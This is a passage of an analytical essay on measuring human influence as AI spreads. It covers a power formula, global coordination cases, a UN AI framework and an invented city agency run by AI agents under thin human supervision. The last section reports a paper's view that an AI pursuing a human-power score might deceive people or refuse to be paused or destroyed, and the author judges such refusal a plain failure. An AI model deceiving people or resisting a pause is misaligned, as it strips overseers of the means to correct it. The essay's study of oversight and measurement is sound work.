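This solves a problem with Cohen's locked room, where only one of ten people can get out. Individual scores couldn't distinguish it from a room whose door has an independent 80% chance of jamming for each person. The group can secure any of 11 results in Cohen's room, so its collective power is $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. In the room with the faulty door, the group can aim for any of 1,024 combinations of people outside, but its chance of getting $k$ particular people out is only $0.2^k$. With the chances squared, as in the formula for one person, its collective power is

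$$\log_2 \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\,(0.2^k)^2 = \log_2 1.04^{10} \approx 0.6 \text{ bits}$$

The higher figure for Cohen's room reflects what its occupants could gain by agreeing on who should leave.

Applying the formula to humanity requires predicting how people behave when they share a goal. If the researcher assumes full cooperation, the result measures what humanity could achieve. If she assumes that people cooperate about as well as they usually do, it measures what humanity would probably achieve. The difference between the two results, in bits, measures how much poor coordination reduces humanity's influence.

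Heitzig and Potham's formula uses the AI system's expected behaviour rather than the worst it could do, so in the example with the back-ups, collective power might stay high after humans had lost their guarantee. There are also far too many groups to measure them all, since 33 people can form more groups than there are people on Earth. It would make sense to start with all humans and the few coalitions that could plausibly act.

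### Smallpox, ozone, climate and AI

The eradication of smallpox is the clearest case of humanity achieving a goal it set. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted the goal at the World Health Assembly in 1959. Progress was slow until the organisation began a more intensive campaign in 1967, when smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The United States and the Soviet Union both supplied vaccine, despite the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

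The goal was recorded long before it was achieved, and without the campaign the disease would have kept spreading. So this was control, though it was exercised by an organisation of governments, and most people alive at the time had no say in its decisions. Coordination was difficult because one country with an uncontrolled outbreak could have reinfected the others. But every country wanted to be rid of the disease, and eradication cost little compared with the benefit.

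Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer as their example of humanity noticing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict the gases. Every country in the UN eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

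A later episode is even better evidence of control, because it shows that the process could correct itself. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Coordination was easier than for most global problems because a fairly small number of companies made the gases and could develop substitutes, and because the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

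Climate change shows how little the capacity to act together achieves by itself. Humans could certainly cut their emissions if everyone agreed, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. An invented example shows why. Suppose there are 50 similar countries, and each can cut its emissions at a cost of $10 billion, which saves every country, including itself, $2 billion in damage. A country that acts alone loses a net $8 billion. If all 50 act, each pays $10 billion and avoids $100 billion in damage.

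Poor coordination can also destroy capacity. In 1990 humans could probably still have kept global warming below 1.5°C. By 2025 UN assessments projected that warming would pass that level, at least for a time, even with rapid emissions cuts. Humanity lost this option without anyone taking it away, and no AI system gained anything from the loss.

The latest test began on 23 November 2026, when Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he made the call at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In July, he had described it as an experiment on society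 "without a plan and without consent", in a speech the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. But a model that obeys only the head of one company is under human control in the sense that a human decides. Guterres seems to want more, since he told the Security Council the next day that the companies building these systems must be accountable. He also asked for common standards for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Together with reports of serious incidents, these would give governments some of what they had for the ozone layer, namely a way to notice problems and an agreed response.

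But the Secretary-General can't bind any government to the framework he calls for, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Concern about AI is widespread. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised it at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But leaders who share a worry may still want different things, like the three blocs that couldn't settle on a rule. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes a divided industry, in which executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September several top executives signed an agreement with President Trump that relies mainly on self-regulation.

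Humans can probably still limit AI if they act together. The most advanced systems need specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres whose power people could cut. Fewer countries would have to cooperate than for the climate, but each has more reason to fear falling behind if it stops first. AI also differs from the other three problems in that it might read the plans for limiting it and react to them, which a virus or a gas can't do.

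If governments do adopt a framework by November 2027, we could test whether humanity has gained any control by checking whether the leading developers do anything they wouldn't have done anyway. The number of signatures won't show this. If the framework only repeats the safety policies that companies already follow, its stated goals would have been met without it.

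## Carrying out an assessment at every level: a worked case

A city can run experiments on one of its own agencies, which nobody can do on humanity as a whole. The figures in this example are all invented. A city benefits agency replaces its 500 caseworkers with AI agents rented from a supplier and keeps 20 people to supervise them. The caseworkers made 100,000 decisions a year, and the agents make 250,000 because the agency can now also look for people who never claimed money they were entitled to.

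The city council has to decide whether to renew the supplier's contract. It wants to know whether claimants, staff, agency leaders or voters have lost influence, and whether the supplier has gained any, so it measures the influence of all five. If it had measured only claimants' influence, it might have found a good result and looked no further.

### Claimants

The council's researchers list 20 things a claimant might want from the agency, such as an emergency advance or a corrected payment, and estimate the chance of getting each. They use Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power, which squares the chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Under the caseworkers, 16 of the requests each had a 50% chance of success and the other four were impossible, which gives every claimant 2.0 bits.

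With the agents, all 20 are possible. The 90% of claimants with straightforward cases have a 70% chance of getting each one, so their power is now 3.3 bits. The other 10% have irregular earnings or no fixed address, which the agents tend to treat as mistakes in the form. Their chance drops to 15% for every request, and their power drops to −1.2 bits.

The researchers report the average, which rises from 2.0 to 2.8 bits. They could have used Heitzig and Potham's total, which gives priority to people with little power. With the priority parameter $\xi$ at 1 and a correction for population size, that figure falls from 2.0 to 1.7, so by this measure claimants lost influence. The result switches from a loss to a gain when $\xi$ drops below about 0.78.

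They also have to choose what to compare the agency with. If claimants in a neighbouring city that kept its caseworkers gained 0.3 bits over the same period, perhaps because of a new law, the agents can account for only about 0.5 of the 0.8 bits.

### Staff, leaders, voters and the supplier

Before the change, each caseworker had about eight hours per decision. In tests from that time, the caseworkers' own judgment determined 70% of outcomes and the leaders' guidance determined the rest. A supervisor now has less than eight minutes per decision. When the researchers plant errors among the agents' decisions, supervisors catch 6% of them. If we take 6% as the share of decisions that supervisors really make, front-line staff now settle 15,000 decisions a year, down from 70,000.

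Counting formal authority would reverse this result, because a person still signs off every decision and the number of decisions has risen from 100,000 to 250,000. Averaging over current employees would also reverse it, since each supervisor settles 750 decisions a year and each caseworker settled only 140. The 750 is accurate, but it leaves out the 480 people who lost their jobs. The average over the original 500 employees falls from 140 to 30.

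To measure the leaders' influence, the researchers change the guidance in a test copy of the system and see which decisions change. New guidance used to alter 30% of 100,000 decisions, or 30,000. It now alters 40% of 250,000, or 100,000. The researchers could instead measure the leaders' control by counting only the decisions that change as the leaders intended. That count also rises, from 27,000 to 60,000. But the number of decisions that change in ways the leaders didn't want rises from 3,000 to 40,000, and Robodebt is a reminder of how much harm such changes can do.

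Voters elect the council, which appoints the leaders, so voters acting together can redirect whatever the leaders can. Their joint influence therefore also rises from 30,000 decisions to 100,000, but one person's vote is no more likely to decide an election than before (about 1 in 970 if 600,000 people vote at random). Voters lose influence, however, if it is measured by what they can guarantee. They could once be sure of having benefits paid on time without AI. Now hiring and training enough caseworkers would take 18 months, and until then voters can have the agents switched off or benefits paid on time, but not both.

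Finally, the researchers get the supplier to change the model's settings. That alters another 20% of decisions, or 50,000, where the supplier previously had no influence. If the supplier rents the same model to 30 similar cities, its influence would cover 1.5 million decisions, but no single city's assessment would include that figure.

| Whose influence | Measure chosen | Before | After | Result with another measure |
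|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Average individual power, in bits | 2.0 | 2.8 | Falls to 1.7 if people with little power get priority |
| Staff | Decisions that front-line staff settle | 70,000 | 15,000 | Rises from 100,000 to 250,000 if signatures count |
| Leaders | Decisions that follow their guidance | 30,000 | 100,000 | Rises less, from 27,000 to 60,000, if only intended changes count |
| Voters | Decisions they could jointly redirect | 30,000 | 100,000 | Falls if they must be able to do without the agents |
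| Supplier | Decisions that follow its settings | 0 | 50,000 | Rises to 1.5 million across 30 cities |

### Crediting the agents' decisions

Supervisors settle 6% of decisions, the leaders' guidance 40% and the supplier's settings 20%. The other 34%, or 85,000 decisions, depend on habits of the model that nobody has found a way to change. (Real categories would overlap, because some decisions would change if either the leaders or the supplier wanted something else.) Whether human influence in the city rose or fell depends on who gets credit for what the agents do:

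| Who gets credit | Decisions credited to humans (100,000 before) | Human share (100% before) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents, for everything supervisors don't settle | 15,000 | 6% |
| Leaders, where the agents follow their guidance | 115,000 | 46% |
| Leaders and the supplier, where the agents follow either | 165,000 | 66% |
| The agency, for everything its agents do | 250,000 | 100% |

So the council could announce that human influence fell by 85%, or that it rose by 15%, 65% or 150%. The third rule is the easiest to defend, because it counts the decisions that would change if people's wishes changed. By that rule, humans determine more decisions than before, but a smaller share of the total.

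The council's choice of rule also determines how the staff's loss of influence is divided between transfer to AI and concentration among humans. The staff's share of all decisions fell from 70% to 6% under every rule. Using the logarithmic split, transfer accounts for 17% of that loss under the third rule and concentration for 83%. Under the last rule, concentration accounts for all of it. Under the first, transfer accounts for 115%, because supervisors now make every decision that humans still make, which partly offsets what the staff lost to the agents.

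### One index or several figures

These tables will not satisfy a mayor who wants a single number. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a long-running dispute over whether to combine indicators or stop at a good set of separate ones. Supporters of combining them value the attention that a single figure attracts, while opponents object that the weights are arbitrary.

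UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global Human Development Index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. The index alone is enough to show that progress has slowed, but finding out why requires the separate figures for health, education and income.

To build an index for the agency, the researchers first need components on a common scale, so they use three percentages: a claimant's average chance of having a request granted (40% before, 64.5% after), the share of decisions that front-line staff settle (70% before, 6% after) and the share that follow the leaders' guidance (30% before, 40% after). They leave out the voters' figure because it is the same as the leaders', and including both would be what the OECD calls double counting. But the OECD also warns in its handbook against dropping an indicator merely because it correlates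 with another, since the two may measure different things.

The next step is to choose the weights. The handbook calls all weights value judgments, including equal ones, whatever method produces them. One option is to give each of several experts 100 points to divide among the indicators, which works for up to about a dozen indicators. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts chose by comparing indicators in pairs.

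The handbook also points out that the weights in an ordinary weighted average set how much of one group's gain offsets another group's loss. If claimants get 60% of the weight and staff 20%, one point gained by claimants makes up for three points lost by staff. Someone who says that claimants matter three times as much as staff may not have meant to accept that trade-off.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

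The method of averaging determines how far a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another. An arithmetic average adds the scores and divides by their number, while a geometric average multiplies them and takes the nth root, where n is the number of scores. The geometric average is lower than the arithmetic one when the scores are uneven. In the OECD's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic average of 6, but the first country's geometric average is 2.14.

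The Human Development Index switched from the arithmetic to the geometric average in 2010:

$$\text{HDI} = (I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

The UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that the old formula treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes, which had been one of the most serious criticisms of the index. For Benin, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric average of these is 0.515, while the arithmetic average used in the old formula would have been 0.525.

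NYU DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a post from a New York University research institute, criticized the new formula for making Africa look worse. The index's makers replied in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like the results. That seems right, and it is a good reason to choose the formula before seeing the results.

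For the agency, the choice can reverse the headline:

| Weights for claimants, staff and leaders | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 46.7 → 36.8 | 43.8 → 24.9 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 44.0 → 47.9 | 42.2 → 36.5 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 42.0 → 56.2 | 41.1 → 48.5 |

The index rises in three of the six cases and falls in the other three. With staff and leaders weighted equally, the arithmetic index rises if claimants get more than about 52% of the weight, and the geometric index rises if they get more than about 69%.

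This table is a simple version of the OECD's *sensitivity analysis*. In the full version, researchers also vary which indicators they include, how they put them on a common scale and how they fill in missing data. They then report a range for each score and identify which of these choices affects it most. If the direction of change depends on the weights, as it does here, the council should publish the separate figures and say that the index is inconclusive.

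An arithmetic average is sometimes better than a geometric one. UNDP still uses an arithmetic average within education, to combine adults' past schooling with children's expected schooling, because many countries with poorly educated adults are trying hard to get every child into school. Online and telephone access to the agency could similarly make up for each other, but a claimant's gain doesn't restore a dismissed caseworker's say. A geometric average also drops to zero if any component does, so if supervisors caught no errors, the agency's index would be zero however much claimants had gained.

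UNDP also publishes a version of its index that adjusts for inequality, which lowers Nepal's score by 30%, from 0.622 to 0.437. The adjustment can't show whether the same people are badly off in several ways, because the data on health, schooling and income come from different surveys. The city would have the same difficulty with a former caseworker who now does odd jobs and claims benefits. He has lost his influence as an employee and has little as a claimant, but separate surveys of staff and claimants would count him as two people.

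### Scores from experts, with the uncertainty stated

The council can't run experiments on everything. It may also want to know, for example, whether staff dare to object to a policy, and for questions like this it could borrow a method from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe how it turns opinions into scores:

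1. About five experts answer each question for a country, typically on a scale from 0 to 4, and state how confident they are.
2. Some experts also rate a second country, and many rate fictional ones, the anchoring vignettes that King and colleagues used in surveys.
3. A statistical model looks for patterns in how experts agree and disagree. It estimates how strict and how reliable each one is, corrects for strictness and gives unreliable experts less weight.
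4. The model produces a best estimate and a range that has a 68% probability of containing the true value.
5. To combine several scores into an index, V-Dem calculates the index hundreds of times with values drawn from the estimates' probability distributions, so the index has a range of its own.

Suppose experts rate how freely the agency's staff can object. The estimate is 2.9 before the change, with a range of 2.5 to 3.3, and 1.6 after it, with a range of 1.1 to 2.1. V-Dem treats a difference as real if the ranges don't overlap, so the council could report a fall. It couldn't do so if the ranges overlapped, as 1.6 to 2.6 and 1.9 to 2.9 do.

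This rule is fairly lenient. If two estimates have equal and independent errors and their 68% ranges barely fail to overlap, error alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time. A council that might cancel a contract because of the result should require a wider gap.

V-Dem also uses a compromise between the two kinds of average. Half of its Electoral Democracy Index is a weighted average of five components, such as clean elections and freedom of expression, and the other half is their product. A country with zero for clean elections and perfect scores on the other four would get 0.75 from the average and zero from the product, for an index of 0.375.

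Coppedge and colleagues report that their formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, because most of the components rise and fall together. At the agency, claimants gained influence while staff lost it. The choice of formula matters most when components move in opposite directions like this, so the agency can't assume that other formulas would give similar results.

The council will want to repeat the assessment in a few years. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions of its dataset, since experts join, leave and revise their earlier ratings. The council should recalculate the old scores with the new method each time, and never compare a new score with one from an old report.

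### Reading the figures together

If the council publishes only three figures, they should be the power of a typical person, the concentration of influence among humans, and the human share. Each can go up or down, which makes eight patterns:

| Individuals | Concentration | Human share | What it suggests | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Up | People are taking decisions back and sharing them widely | Whether they can still act if AI help is withdrawn |
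| Up | Down | Down | AI helps most people but its own influence grows faster | Whether people together could still reverse the change |
| Up | Up | Up | Most people gain, and a few who direct AI gain far more | The scores of the least powerful, and whether AI follows its owners' wishes |
| Up | Up | Down | Better services hide a loss of say to a few people and to AI | Whether the services could run without AI |
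| Down | Down | Up | People have restricted useful AI, or have to agree before anything happens | How many proposals pass, and what people could do before |
| Down | Down | Down | Gradual disempowerment that reaches the powerful too | Whether owners and officials can redirect what AI does in their name |
| Down | Up | Up | A few people are taking power from the rest | Who could remove them, and how many would have to refuse orders |
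| Down | Up | Down | A few people and AI are both gaining, or AI secretly serves the few | Whose orders the AI follows when they conflict |

The agency fits the fourth pattern if the council uses the average for claimants and credits leaders and the supplier with what they can change. Leaders' share of human influence over its decisions rose from 30% to 61%, while the human share of all influence fell from 100% to 66%. But if the council gives priority to people with little power, claimants' influence went down and the agency fits the last pattern. The council should test both explanations before it renews the contract.

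*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists two tasks among Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities. One is to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. The other is to find the thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical. The table helps with the first task, but for the second the council would need figures for many years, or for many agencies at different stages of automation.

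### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose the council ties the supplier's fee to claimants' scores. The supplier could raise the scores at no cost by offering 20 more options, such as the colour and typeface of letters, and honouring claimants' choices every time. If the researchers add these options to the list of goals, the score for claimants with irregular earnings rises from −1.2 bits to 4.4, although they are no more likely to get an emergency advance.

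The agency could also raise its score by getting rid of the people with low scores. If it refers its 10,000 difficult cases to a charity, the figure that gives priority to people with little power rises from 1.7 to 3.3 bits. To prevent both tricks, the council could fix the list of goals in advance and keep following everyone who was a claimant at the start. It should also settle the weights and the rule for crediting the agents' decisions before it has any results, or the leaders will be tempted to choose the rule that gives a human share of 100%.

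A fixed list will lead the agency to neglect whatever isn't on it. The OECD warns that an index can lead to bad policy if it ignores things that are hard to measure. Claimants who gave up applying are one example. The council could have researchers interview a random sample of residents each year and ask what they wanted from the agency but didn't get.

Experts can come under pressure too. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, partly for their safety and partly because governments have reason to influence ratings that can affect their country's standing. It also checks for implausible patterns, such as an expert giving the same answer to every question, but it has discarded the ratings of fewer than a dozen of its 5,000 experts, according to Coppedge and colleagues. Secrecy would be harder in a single city, where everyone may know who the five experts on benefits are, so the council might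 do better to recruit them from elsewhere.

The most serious risk arises if the AI agents themselves pursue the score. Heitzig and Potham (2025) list possible side effects of an AI system that tries to increase their measure of human power. It might deceive people, shift power from one person to another, or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it. They point out that it would do these things only when doing so raised total human power, so they are unsure whether the side effects are undesirable.

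For the agency, at least, a refusal to be paused would be a plain failure. A pause might well reduce the power of claimants with straightforward cases, but if the council couldn't pause the agents, it would lose its means of correcting everything else, including the score. The council should therefore treat being able to stop the agents as a requirement, test it separately, and let no gain in claimants' bits offset a failure.
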